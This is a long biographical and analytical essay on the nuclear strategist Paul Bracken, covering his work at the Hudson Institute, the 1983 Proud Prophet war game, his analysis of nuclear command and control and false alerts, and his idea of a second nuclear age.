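# Paul Bracken: from Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute to Yale, and from nuclear command to AI

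## Career: engineering, the Hudson Institute, Yale and government advice

Paul Bracken is an American strategist and professor emeritus at Yale University who has written about nuclear weapons since the early 1980s. He trained in engineering and then in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions. He spent about ten years at the Hudson Institute, the think tank that the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn founded in 1961. His main books are *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), *Fire in the East* (1999) and *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012).

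Since about 2020 Bracken's name has also come up in debates on artificial intelligence, because he thinks AI is making it possible to find the many nuclear missiles that survive by moving and hiding. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues more broadly that AI "will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces and strategy", and that few people have recognised this.

The terms deterrence, first strike and survivability recur throughout Bracken's writing. Deterrence means keeping an enemy from attacking by convincing its leaders that they would lose more from the retaliation than they could gain from the attack. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Survivability is the ability of a nuclear force to survive a first strike with enough weapons left to retaliate. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival can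 find and hit 60 of them. The remaining 40 could each wreck a city, so attacking would be suicidal. If the rival can hit 98, its leaders might be tempted to attack, and the country that owns the missiles, knowing this, might be tempted to fire first. The ability to locate missiles therefore directly affects whether leaders in a crisis feel safe waiting.

Command and control covers the people, procedures and communications through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. A country could have plenty of missiles left after an attack and still fail to retaliate because everyone with the authority to give the order is dead or the order never reaches the crews. Command and control can also fail in the opposite way, with weapons going off when no leader wanted a war.

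### From Columbia to Yale

Bracken took his first degree in engineering at Columbia University and his doctorate in operations research at Yale, according to *Paul Bracken*, his biography as a senior fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Operations research developed during the Second World War, when British and American scientists worked on questions such as how large a convoy should be or how deep a depth charge should explode. The analyst defines an organisation's goals and constraints, then calculates how moving resources from one use to another changes the result.

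Cold War planners applied the same reasoning to nuclear targeting. In a 2012 talk at the Carnegie Council, a forum on international ethics in New York, Bracken recalled Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, standing beside big charts of "concave marginal-return functions" (transcript in Bracken and Myers, 2012, *The Second Nuclear Age*). The curves flattened as they rose because each additional megaton dropped on the Soviet Union would destroy less than the one before, so past a certain point there was little reason to buy more. Bracken called this a "clinical rationality", a term that also fits the discipline he was trained in, and contrasted it with the nationalism and hysteria he expected in later nuclear crises.

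Bracken worked at Hudson before joining the Yale faculty. According to his publisher's profile, Macmillan's *Paul Bracken*, he was on the senior staff under Kahn and was also a consultant at the RAND Corporation, the California research organisation where Kahn had made his name. According to Carnegie Council's *Paul Bracken*, he spent ten years at Hudson and led its management consulting division. That business experience is unusual for a nuclear strategist and is relevant to his later writing on AI, which relies heavily on examples from business.

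The dates are less certain. Bracken's two degrees are sometimes dated to 1971 and 1982, but none of these three biographies dates the degrees, the Hudson years or the Yale appointment. His time under Kahn ended no later than July 1983, when Kahn died. If 1982 is right for the doctorate, he probably finished it while still at Hudson or soon after leaving, and his first book followed within about a year.

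His work at Hudson is also thinly documented. A tribute on a defence website, SLDinfo's *Dr. Paul Bracken* (2026), credits him with contributions there to arms control dialogues, military modelling and "multinational risk frameworks", but names no study, client or date. The evidence for his consulting post and his place on Kahn's senior staff is stronger than the evidence for these projects.

Bracken's title at Yale has at different times included public policy, management and political science. Columbia's listing for his 2010 talk, *The Second Nuclear Age*, gave his title as Professor of Management and Professor of Political Science. The Yale School of Management now lists him as Professor Emeritus of Management, while his 2026 essay also includes political science in his title. The variation probably reflects a joint appointment more than any change in his work. He taught executives as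 well as students, and the Columbia listing announced his forthcoming book on the use of scenarios in business.

### How Herman Kahn worked

Kahn's first book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), made him famous and appalled many readers. He argued that people could analyse nuclear war, however terrible it would be, that some outcomes would be far worse than others, and that shelters and defences could change how many people lived. People came to associate him with the phrase "thinking about the unthinkable".

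William Schneider, who joined Hudson in 1968 and later became an under secretary of state, gives the fullest description here of Kahn's working habits. He spoke at an event for Kahn's hundredth birthday, which the Hudson Institute published as *The Centenary of Herman Kahn*. His account is concrete, but he is an admirer speaking at the institute Kahn founded. He does not mention Bracken, so anything about what Bracken took from Kahn is inference.

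Kahn had a background in mathematical and statistical modelling, but according to Schneider he found models too confining for public policy. He preferred scenarios, which were invented but detailed sequences of events that a group could work through step by step. In the early 1960s, Hudson wrote one about an uprising in East Germany and how other countries would react. Specialists working through a scenario could interrupt each other ("have you thought about this?") and identify second- and third-order consequences that a model with fixed variables would leave out. The analyst could also add a surprise. Schneider's example was Germany's offer of an alliance with Mexico against the United States in the Zimmermann Telegram of 1917, which few people modelling the First World War would have included.

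The groups were deliberately mixed. Schneider's first day at work was the day in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia, and Kahn called the whole staff together to discuss it, along with the war in Vietnam and tensions in the Middle East. One of Schneider's colleagues, Frank Armbruster, had been a railway fireman and had written a master's thesis on the Trans-Siberian line, which he finished in the spring of 1950, just before the Korean War made American intelligence intensely interested in that railway. Schneider thought RAND's deep specialists sometimes found it harder to connect one field with another. Kahn wanted people "informed by their expertise, but not limited by it", who would treat a problem from the outset as a system of interacting parts.

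Kahn also expected his staff to be able to argue an opponent's case better than the opponent could. Hudson published a book in which staff members openly disagreed about whether the United States could win in Vietnam. Arguing an opponent's case is useful practice for a nuclear strategist because deterrence depends on what the other side believes. A planner who can only caricature Soviet reasoning will misjudge what deters Soviet leaders.

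Kahn's most important idea for Bracken is the escalation ladder, which Kahn set out in *On Escalation* (1965). Its forty-four steps lead from a crisis that is little more than posturing to a "spasm" of nuclear war in which each side fires everything. Nuclear use begins only about halfway up, and on many of the higher rungs the two sides use some nuclear weapons and hold back others. The ladder gives planners a vocabulary for the stages between peace and annihilation. It also suggests that leaders might stop partway, or bargain over whether to go higher. Critics have always worried that showing so many places to stop may make stopping look easier than it is.

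Bracken kept Kahn's vocabulary. In a January 2013 interview with SLDinfo, he said that deterrence needs to be broken into smaller pieces and that he didn't think anyone could discuss it without also discussing escalation. He also kept the system view, describing the world's nuclear powers in the Carnegie Council talk as "a system of interacting parts". Detailed recollections of Kahn are harder to find in Bracken's published remarks, and the resemblance in method is better evidence of influence than anecdotes would be.

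### Advisory posts

Bracken has advised the American government for much of his career, mostly on panels whose work is not public. He served for many years on the Chief of Naval Operations Executive Panel, which advises the navy's most senior officer, according to FPRI and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a policy group whose board of advisors he joined. NPEC also lists him as a visiting scholar at the CIA; a member of an advisory group for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons; and a consultant to the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals. The executive-education company CuriosityU, in *Paul Bracken*, lists him as co-chair of the board of advisors of the Naval War College and the Naval Postgraduate School. He is also a senior fellow at FPRI and sits on its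 board of advisors.

These short promotional biographies share some wording, which suggests that they come from a text Bracken supplied. There is no particular reason to doubt that he held these posts, but the biographies don't link any of them to a specific memo or decision. They show that he had access, but not how much difference his advice made. Much more is public about only one piece of his government work, the 1983 war game known as Proud Prophet.

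### Proud Prophet, 1983

Ronald Reagan's administration took office in 1981 facing a large Soviet arms build-up and many competing ideas for dealing with it, which nobody had tested together under pressure. Some strategists favoured launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Others proposed a single nuclear shot as a demonstration, a limited nuclear war, strikes on Soviet command and control, or attacks on Soviet bases in the Far East to draw forces away from Europe.

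In War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official who taught at the Army War College, reconstructs what happened next. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up a small strategy group. Weinberger hired the defence analyst Phillip Karber to run it. In November 1981 the economist Thomas Schelling, who had run crisis games at RAND, proposed a game played by the real decision-makers. He had wanted one under President Kennedy, but McNamara had opposed it. Weinberger agreed on condition that his part stay secret. He thought the other players would behave differently if they knew, and he feared a leak to Moscow when tensions were already high.

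Preparation took a year and a half. Preliminary play began in May 1983 and the fighting phase on 13 June. The twelve days of play were spread over seven weeks. More than 200 people took part, from the armed services, the CIA, the State Department and military commands around the world. Weinberger and General John Vessey, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Karber stood in for Weinberger and a retired air force general for Vessey. Schelling directed the umpires. The red team followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The blue team used NATO's doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. NATO's doctrine had three stages: defend directly, escalate deliberately if defence fails, and launch a general nuclear attack if escalation fails too.

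The war began with a covert biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to trace the attack. Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces then invaded. NATO held in the centre and south but began to give way in the north, and the Soviet side used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When the northern line was close to breaking, Weinberger authorised eleven very small nuclear artillery shells.

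The Soviet side responded in kind, the front steadied, and for a short while restraint looked possible. Then both sides began hitting ports, bridges and airfields behind the lines with larger weapons. Next they hit military targets with strategic warheads, which also destroyed nearby cities. Both sides used a simulated hotline to explain that their strikes were limited, but neither believed the other. By the seventh day of nuclear fighting, London, Paris and every major city in Germany and Poland had been destroyed, and the war had spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. Weinberger ordered the general nuclear attack. In his 2012 book, Bracken puts the dead at half a billion, with at least as many more likely to die of radiation and starvation.

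On Kahn's escalation ladder, each side had chosen a low rung and announced that it meant to stay there. American planners had assumed that a small nuclear strike would shock Soviet leaders into a ceasefire. The red team saw the strike as an attack on their country and its honour, and retaliated harder.

Sources disagree about Bracken's role. The SLDinfo tribute describes him as leading the exercise, while Frank Jones calls him a "chronicler". The details favour Jones. Karber created and ran the game, and Schelling directed the umpires. The plan also provided for an independent observer, a "Thucydidean chronicler" (after the Greek historian), who would move between the two sides and record how they made decisions. Bracken did not run the game, but he had unusual access as a witness, which put him in a good position to write about it.

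The National Defense University's report dates from January 1984, and the Pentagon released a heavily redacted version in December 2012. The released text confirms the organisations involved, the aims (among them finding opportunities to end a war once it had started) and the assumptions behind the red team's strategy, but it omits the findings. Jones's account of the fighting relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Karber and a New York Times article, so the death toll cannot be checked against the released report.

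Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey judged many of the competing strategies irresponsible or beyond American capabilities after the game, and dropped launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. Vessey spent the following years revising the war plans, giving more weight to conventional forces. It is hard to say how much the game contributed to these changes. It was a single run, with Americans playing the Soviets, but Jones notes that games in 2004 and 2018 ended in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the result depended on who played which role. There were also real scares later in 1983, including a Soviet false alarm that September. Reagan had announced his missile defence programme in March, before play began, though some accounts link it to the game.

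According to Bracken, Weinberger learned that the United States was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because its leaders did not understand how one unfolds. Bracken's first book, published the same year, was about how crises unfold.

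## The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces (1983): how an alert could lead to war

Bracken's first book is about the organisations that controlled nuclear weapons. Most public argument in the early 1980s was about how many missiles each side had, how accurate they were and what a treaty should count. Bracken argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had joined their warning systems to their weapons so closely that a crisis could lead to a war neither government had chosen. He worried more about what would happen once both governments, for sensible reasons, had put their forces on alert than about a faulty computer or a mad officer, which he thought very unlikely to start a war.

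An alert is a raised state of readiness. Crews go to their bombers, submarines leave port, and commanders remove some of the peacetime checks that slow the use of weapons.

### Joining warning to weapons

The United States built its warning network in layers, starting with radars to detect bombers in the 1950s, then adding radars to detect missiles and, in the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. According to Chotard's (1984) summary of Bracken's history in *Review of The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, the amount of data kept growing while the time to analyse it shrank. Influence shifted towards the officers who watched for an attack around the clock and had responses ready to propose. The president kept the formal power to decide, but these officers shaped the decision before it reached him.

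A missile from a Soviet silo would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast would take less. Bombers survive only if they take off before the missiles land, so their crews have to react to a warning before anyone can be sure it is real. In a declassified 1980 memo, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the bomber force had to go to a higher state of alert on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning might look afterwards. The National Security Archive, a research institute, has published the memo.

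Bracken called this tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance in one part of the system spreads quickly through the rest. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an article he later adapted from the book, he described the shift from loose to tight coupling as the greatest single change in nuclear forces in twenty-five years. A conventional army survives by being loosely coupled, so that a general can lose a division and save the rest. But a single submarine could destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership. Nuclear commanders therefore try to manage every small threat from the centre, with immediate warning and prearranged reactions.

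### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live display. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and American missile and submarine bases automatically went on higher alert.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds an episode that officials kept from the press. According to the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, the military aide William Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time and said other warning systems showed no launches. Bracken blamed an operator's mistake, as the Pentagon did, but NORAD's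 commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The second case began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller sent crews to start their engines. Bracken writes that they readied about a hundred B-52s and the president's emergency aircraft, and that the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

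The cause was a failed 46-cent chip in a machine that passed NORAD's results to other commands. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. Officers soon doubted the warning because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

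Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee and concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since people had caught the machines' error. Bracken thought they had overlooked the main problem, which was that one cheap part had set off reactions thousands of miles away.

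One detail in the senators' report supports Bracken. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a formal "threat assessment conference" to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the standing procedure, calling the conference also started takeoff preparations for the Pacific command aircraft, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The senators were right that nobody came close to firing a weapon, but a prearranged reaction had continued after the reason for it was gone.

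Bracken also writes that NORAD and other commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. That figure doesn't fit the senators' count of 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 alone and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, all prompted by a harmless physical signal or by changes to the sensors. Conferences on possible threats to North America numbered 78 and 69 in the same periods. Bracken's total is far too low for the routine conferences and, if the rate of those 18 months held through 1982, nearly four times too high for the possible threats. Still, his argument requires only that the system cope with frequent alarms in peacetime, and the senators' figures support that too.

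### How one side's precaution becomes the other side's warning

Bracken argued that an alert in one country could spread to the other because each superpower's sensors also monitored the other's forces. He thought the two arsenals had in some respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system". A protective move by one side would show up almost at once on the other's sensors, and commanders there would have to guard against it even if they did not know what it meant.

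His example dates from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have hit bomber bases, command centres or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. SAC raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft to other airfields, partly to show Moscow it had noticed them. The submarines soon returned to their usual stations. Bracken infers that Soviet satellites or other sensors had detected the bombers moving. That is plausible, but the submarines might have left anyway, and even if he is right, the exchange calmed things down.

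Other evidence suggests that the Soviet side reacted less readily than his model implies. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) accepts the idea of a single interacting system but reports that Pentagon officials detected no rise in Soviet readiness after the alert of 3 June 1980. The Soviet specialist Stephen Meyer wrote in 1985 that Moscow kept no strategic bombers on alert and had only a small fraction of its submarine missiles ready to retaliate after a surprise attack. Chotard notes that Bracken concentrated on the American case and extrapolated that the Soviet Union had developed in the same way. An outsider could do little else at the time, but the two halves of the system were probably less alike than Bracken thought.

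Bracken expected the danger to rise sharply above a certain level of alert. In 1978 each side could see that only part of the other's force was moving. But on a full alert, reports from around the world would flood headquarters and staffs would fall back on prearranged responses. Many of the checks that normally dampen an overreaction would also be gone, which, he writes, "is what it means to go on alert."

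Each side might then disperse nuclear weapons from storage, authorise conventional attacks on submarines or interfere with satellites. People might begin to flee the cities. Leaders who saw this happening on the other side could conclude that war was certain and that their only choice was whether to strike first or second.

### Why several failures are worse than one

Bracken thought that the risk of war from a single failure had fallen since the 1950s because each new layer of warning brought new checks. Combinations of failures are much harder to guard against. If a warning network can fail in twenty ways, engineers can study all twenty, but there are also 190 pairs of failures, 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four, even before counting the different ways people might respond.

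Redundancy also works best when failures are unrelated. If a satellite and a radar each gave a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, independently of each other, both would do so in the same hour about once in 11,000 years. A crisis weakens that protection because it puts more ships and aircraft on the move, which makes ambiguous reports more likely to arrive together. It also makes officers more ready to believe the worst, and so more likely to connect those reports.

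The night of 5 November 1956 is Bracken's main example. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, Soviet troops were putting down the Hungarian uprising, and Moscow had just issued a strong warning to London and Paris. Four reports then reached American commanders:

| Report | What was happening |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans on radar |
| A hundred Soviet MiG fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort for Syria's president, returning from Moscow |
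| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had come down with a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A long-scheduled exercise |

General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports might "trigger off all the NATO operations plan", which then meant all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Bracken's point is that any one of the four reports might have been easy to dismiss, but because they coincided, they looked like the start of an attack.

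The case is good evidence that people misread coincidences in a crisis. It is weaker evidence for tight coupling, which Bracken dates mostly to later years, and he concedes that the White House reaction is not fully known. He argues that the danger has grown since 1956 because sensors now cover more of the world and will pick up more unrelated events at once.

### The comparison with 1914

Bracken returned repeatedly to the summer of 1914. In his account, the decision to mobilise, rather than the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand alone, set Europe's armies in motion. Each army's orders prompted the next army's, and the alerts worked "like ratchets", able to move towards war but not back towards peace. The politicians lost control of events because everyone carried out the plans, not because anything malfunctioned.

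An essay on the book in The New York Review of Books of 17 January 1985 adds an account of Russia's mobilisation. Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, which might have kept Germany out. The general in charge of mobilisation objected that a partial call-up would raise too few troops and wreck the timetable for a full one. The tsar gave in and ordered full mobilisation.

The comparison holds best for this kind of rigidity, where staffs write plans years in advance and leaders find in a crisis that they have no other options. Odom, the aide who telephoned Brzezinski in 1979, reached the same conclusion from inside the government. He told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that the more he considered how the American military was organised, the more it reminded him of 1914.

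It is weaker as an account of why leaders go to war. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, shows that Europeans before 1914 increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage and wars to be short. Few leaders in the 1980s could have believed that about nuclear war. The Harvard analyst Joseph Nye argued that nuclear weapons act as a crystal ball, and that Europe's leaders would have stayed at peace if they had seen what was coming. The New York Review essayist replied that although leaders may consult the crystal ball, the machinery operates without it. That is a fair answer if the machinery can act without the leaders, which is the point in dispute.

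Historians have also become less inclined to blame the timetables. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, they now give more weight to German responsibility than to accident, though they do not wholly discount accident. An H-Diplo/ISSF forum on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of July 1914 notes that moving towards the brink was also a way of bargaining, because the danger of war pushed states to compromise. Bracken's claim that "almost nothing else could have occurred" in 1914 is therefore too strong.

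Nuclear alerts have been lowered as well as raised. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Sagan and Suri, describes one that President Nixon secretly ordered in October 1969 to pressure Moscow and Hanoi over Vietnam, and no war followed. Bracken's ratchet is a prediction about both superpowers being on high alert together, which is a harder case than one side sending a signal.

### Predelegation

A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has to decide who may order retaliation if the president is dead or can't be reached. One answer is predelegation, in which the president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances. Nathan Twining, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 1966 memoirs that common sense required it.

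According to the New York Review essay, Bracken described a chain of command that ran from the president through the defense secretary to five senior commanders and then to the units that held the weapons. Authority belonged to the highest person in the chain who was still alive and in contact. SAC could act on its own if it could not reach the president, and even individual bomber pilots could proceed if they could not reach SAC.

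The actual rules were among the government's most closely held secrets, so outsiders could not check this account. The claim about pilots is the hardest to accept, because it seems to conflict with the air force's practice of having bombers turn back unless ordered to attack.

Under predelegation, killing the president no longer prevents retaliation and may even trigger it. An enemy who understands this has less reason to attack the leadership.

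The same arrangement makes a war hard to stop. Bracken points out that if no national leader were in control, Moscow would have to negotiate a ceasefire with all five American commands separately, possibly while its own command was fragmented. A simple order to attack is also easier to send over damaged communications than an order to attack some targets, spare others and wait. In one exercise under Carter, a simulated Soviet strike on command posts and communications cut the president off from his forces, leaving a choice between all-out war and doing nothing. The Carter and Reagan administrations funded communications meant to rebuild themselves piece by piece, but Bracken doubted they would work.

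Moscow faced the same problem. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders semi-automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. The political scientist Peter Feaver later called the underlying trade-off the "always/never dilemma" because weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise.

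### The debate over accidental war

The New York Review essayist called the book "probably the single most important book" on nuclear weapons in recent years. Chotard found it convincing and well documented, and agreed that a minor political crisis was more dangerous than a technical error.

Solly Zuckerman, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, was less impressed. In The New York Review of Books in August 1985, he reviewed *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a Harvard collection with a chapter by Bracken on accidental war. Bracken was confident that a mechanical failure would not start a war. Zuckerman contrasted this confidence with the work of the journalist Daniel Ford, who had reported that NORAD had obsolete computers and a dead telephone line to the White House.

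Bracken and Zuckerman then disagreed in letters about whether the review had been fair. Bracken wrote that he considered the risk minimal in peacetime but considerable in a crisis, and that people became complacent because they formed their ideas about it in peacetime. Zuckerman replied that this was "not very profound". The statement isn't profound on its own, but Bracken's letter leaves out the book's explanation that a crisis is different because an alert removes the checks that make peacetime safe.

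Thomas Schelling (1960) had already made a more basic objection in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He argued that accidents can trigger decisions but only decisions cause wars, so governments should also work on constraining the decisions. Bracken could accept most of this. In his scenario somebody still decides to fire, but an alert has left that person with minutes to choose and made waiting look more dangerous than firing.

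Later research mostly supported Bracken on the condition of the command system. In *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (1993), the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair found that both superpowers' command systems were highly vulnerable to attack and prone to launch on warning and to delegate authority to fire. He judged that the risk of unintended escalation in a crisis was greater than most people had recognised. He also found that the Soviet system was generally more tightly controlled than the American one, another difference between the two sides of what Bracken described as a single system.

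The political scientist Scott Sagan drew a similar lesson from the false alerts. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials would have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers or worse, if a false warning had come during a Soviet missile test or serious tension with Moscow. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let the military avoid asking what was wrong with its organisation.

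Sagan called the difficulty of using these incidents as evidence "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase quoted in a Hudson Institute paper. A false alarm that officers catch in time may show that the safeguards work or how often the system depends on them. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 can't settle the question for a crisis, because they happened in peacetime with the checks in place. Borning adds that, as far as the public record shows, the two command systems had never been on high alert at the same time.

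## The books of 1999 and 2012: nuclear weapons after the Cold War

Bracken's 1983 book was about two governments and the systems that connected them. By the time he published *Fire in the East* in 1999, eight years after the Soviet Union collapsed, he thought nuclear weapons were becoming more important, mostly because of events in Asia. Many officials in Washington expected the weapons to matter less and less.

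### *Fire in the East* (1999)

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Later that year North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. In early 2000 Bracken restated much of the book in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Rise of Asia's Militaries*, where he called 1998 a more significant year than 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell. The year 1998 was also 500 years after Vasco da Gama reached India with cannon-armed ships, beginning a period of Western military dominance that Bracken thought was ending.

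The countries he had in mind form an arc of about six thousand miles, from Israel through Syria, Iraq, Iran, Pakistan, India and China to North Korea. Some were building nuclear weapons and others chemical or biological ones. They had ballistic missiles in common, so the "second nuclear age" of his subtitle covered more than nuclear weapons from the start.

Bracken explained the appeal of missiles with an idea from the business theorist Clayton Christensen, who distinguished technologies that sustain a leader's advantage from those that disrupt it. Nobody could beat IBM at building computers, but Microsoft beat it by making software the valuable part of the business. Similarly, no Asian army could match American tanks and aircraft, but missiles could threaten the few large bases near the fighting that American forces depended on. During the 1991 Gulf War, supplies piled up at the Dhahran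 airfield in Saudi Arabia, where one missile with a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead could have disrupted the whole operation. Bracken doubted that missile defences would remove this threat, because flight times within the Middle East are only about ten minutes and a rival can respond by building more missiles.

In *Fire in the East* (1999), Bracken pointed out that China and India had taken in foreign investment and expanded their arsenals at the same time. This went against a common hope of the 1990s that countries would lose interest in nuclear weapons as they opened up to trade. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argued that the global economy was giving governments the cash to buy nuclear technology.

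A review essay from the Hoover Institution gives reason to doubt that growth was the main cause. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had grown rich without building nuclear weapons because the United States protected them. North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria had missed the boom and turned to these weapons because they had neither strong conventional forces nor dependable allies. The weapons were also cheap enough that slower growth would have done little to stop them. American protection therefore seems to explain the pattern better than growth does. Bracken's more modest point, that growth does not remove the demand for weapons, fits China and India well.

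The Hoover reviewer also cautioned against overstating the loss of American freedom of action. Britain could not dominate continental Europe even at the height of its power, and the United States rarely needs to attack another country's core interests, with Taiwan the main exception. Leaders with small arsenals value them as "crown jewels" and are unlikely to risk them in a war they would lose. The reviewer called Bracken's remedies the weakest part of the book, and Publishers Weekly also found him unclear about what the West should do.

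### Who came up with the name

At the Carnegie Council in 2012, Bracken said he had asked himself what to call the period after the first nuclear age and "came up with this insight of calling it the second nuclear age". Other people had been using the phrase for years, though he may well have thought of it independently.

The British-American strategist Colin Gray used the phrase "second nuclear age" as the title of a chapter in a defence annual for 1995–96. Payne (1996) used it in the title of a book, *Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age*, for which Gray wrote the foreword. In January 1997 the Foreign Policy Research Institute published a review essay, *Proliferation in the Second Nuclear Age*, which covered Payne's book among others. Gray's book *The Second Nuclear Age* came out in 1999, the same year as Bracken's *Fire in the East*.

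Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, credits Gray with coining the term. Payne was writing a tribute to Gray, but he could have claimed the credit himself, which makes his account more believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) repeats the claim in a text adapted from Payne's, so it isn't separate evidence.

Bracken's other writing does not support his claim either. The abstract of his 2003 article *The Structure of the Second Nuclear Age* calls the phrase "a loose term that has been used" to describe the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In *The 'New' Nuclear Age Is Not New*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, he wrote only that he and Gray "preferred" it. Bracken did not coin the name, but he popularised it and gave it his own definition.

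Gray and Bracken also used the term "second nuclear age" somewhat differently. Gray meant the period after the Cold War, in which he expected nuclear weapons to stay important and great-power rivalry to return. Bracken defined it as the spread of nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to the Cold War.

### What the second nuclear age is

By Bracken's definition, the second nuclear age began during the first. In the full 2003 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he suggested India's 1974 test as a possible start. It took a long time for anyone to react, and he compared this delay to the two decades the internet existed before it changed the economy. He also likes to cite 1969, when China put its nuclear forces on alert against the Soviet Union, another communist state. On an early visit to China, he tracked down one of the generals involved.

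Douglas Shaw, who reviewed the 2012 book in *Arms Control Today* ("Rethinking the Utility of Nuclear Weapons"), thought the overlap clouded the analysis. As he read it, Bracken had conceded that his second nuclear age was neither second nor an age. This is a fair complaint about the label, which better describes a kind of nuclear politics, with several players and local quarrels, than a period.

The 2003 essay gives the clearest account of why the number of players matters. Bracken borrowed the idea of a "truel", a duel with three people, from the game theorist Martin Shubik. When two countries have forces that can survive an attack, both are safer waiting than firing. With three countries, waiting can become a way to win, because the other two may use up their missiles on each other and leave the one that waited to destroy whatever remains. The others know this, so a country that holds its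 fire no longer reassures them. No three nuclear states are quite in this position. China, India and Pakistan come closest, but China and Pakistan are partners.

Bracken thinks nuclear weapons spread from "natural causes", meaning the fear, greed and nationalism that have always driven relations between states. In *The Bomb Returns for a Second Act* (2012), his summary of the new book, he adds distrust of the United States. Countries that cannot compete with American conventional forces want something that makes attacking them too risky. He told the Carnegie audience that almost any group of Americans playing Iran in a war game would decide to get the bomb, and that he had tried this several times.

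He divides the nuclear states into major and secondary powers, drawing the line at a GDP of about $2 trillion. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India are major powers. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are secondary ones. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and India was slightly below it in 2012. He also remarks that India had virtually become an accepted nuclear power, even though it never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which only five countries may have nuclear weapons.

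In 2012 Bracken counted nine nuclear states and wrote that all except the United States were modernising their forces. David Leaumont, an air force major who reviewed Bracken's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, agreed but found the statement too vague to convince a sceptic. The claim was open to challenge even then, since the United States was refurbishing old warheads and designing a new missile submarine.

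The United States is now building new land-based missiles (the Sentinel, which is years late), new submarines and a new bomber, so all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. Laird's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* (2025) takes the arms race between the United States, Russia and China as confirmation of Bracken's warnings. But those are all major powers, and in 2012 Bracken thought secondary powers were much more dangerous.

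### Regional capitals, nationalism and terrorism

The secondary powers worried Bracken because they could start a nuclear war themselves. During the Cold War, he argued, a nuclear war would have required a decision in Washington or Moscow. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Fidel Castro wanted control of the Soviet weapons on the island, but Soviet officials were never going to give it to him. Now the decision could be made in Tel Aviv, Islamabad or Pyongyang. He overstates the contrast, since China could have started a nuclear war in 1969 and Israel had the bomb by its 1973 war with Egypt and Syria. But he is right that the superpowers had more control over their allies than anyone has over these governments.

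He also expected leaders in regional crises to face more public anger than American leaders had in the Cuban missile crisis, when crowds did not fill Times Square to demand the destruction of the Russians as an inferior people. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, or Israel and Iran, he thought crowds might push leaders into positions they could not back out of.

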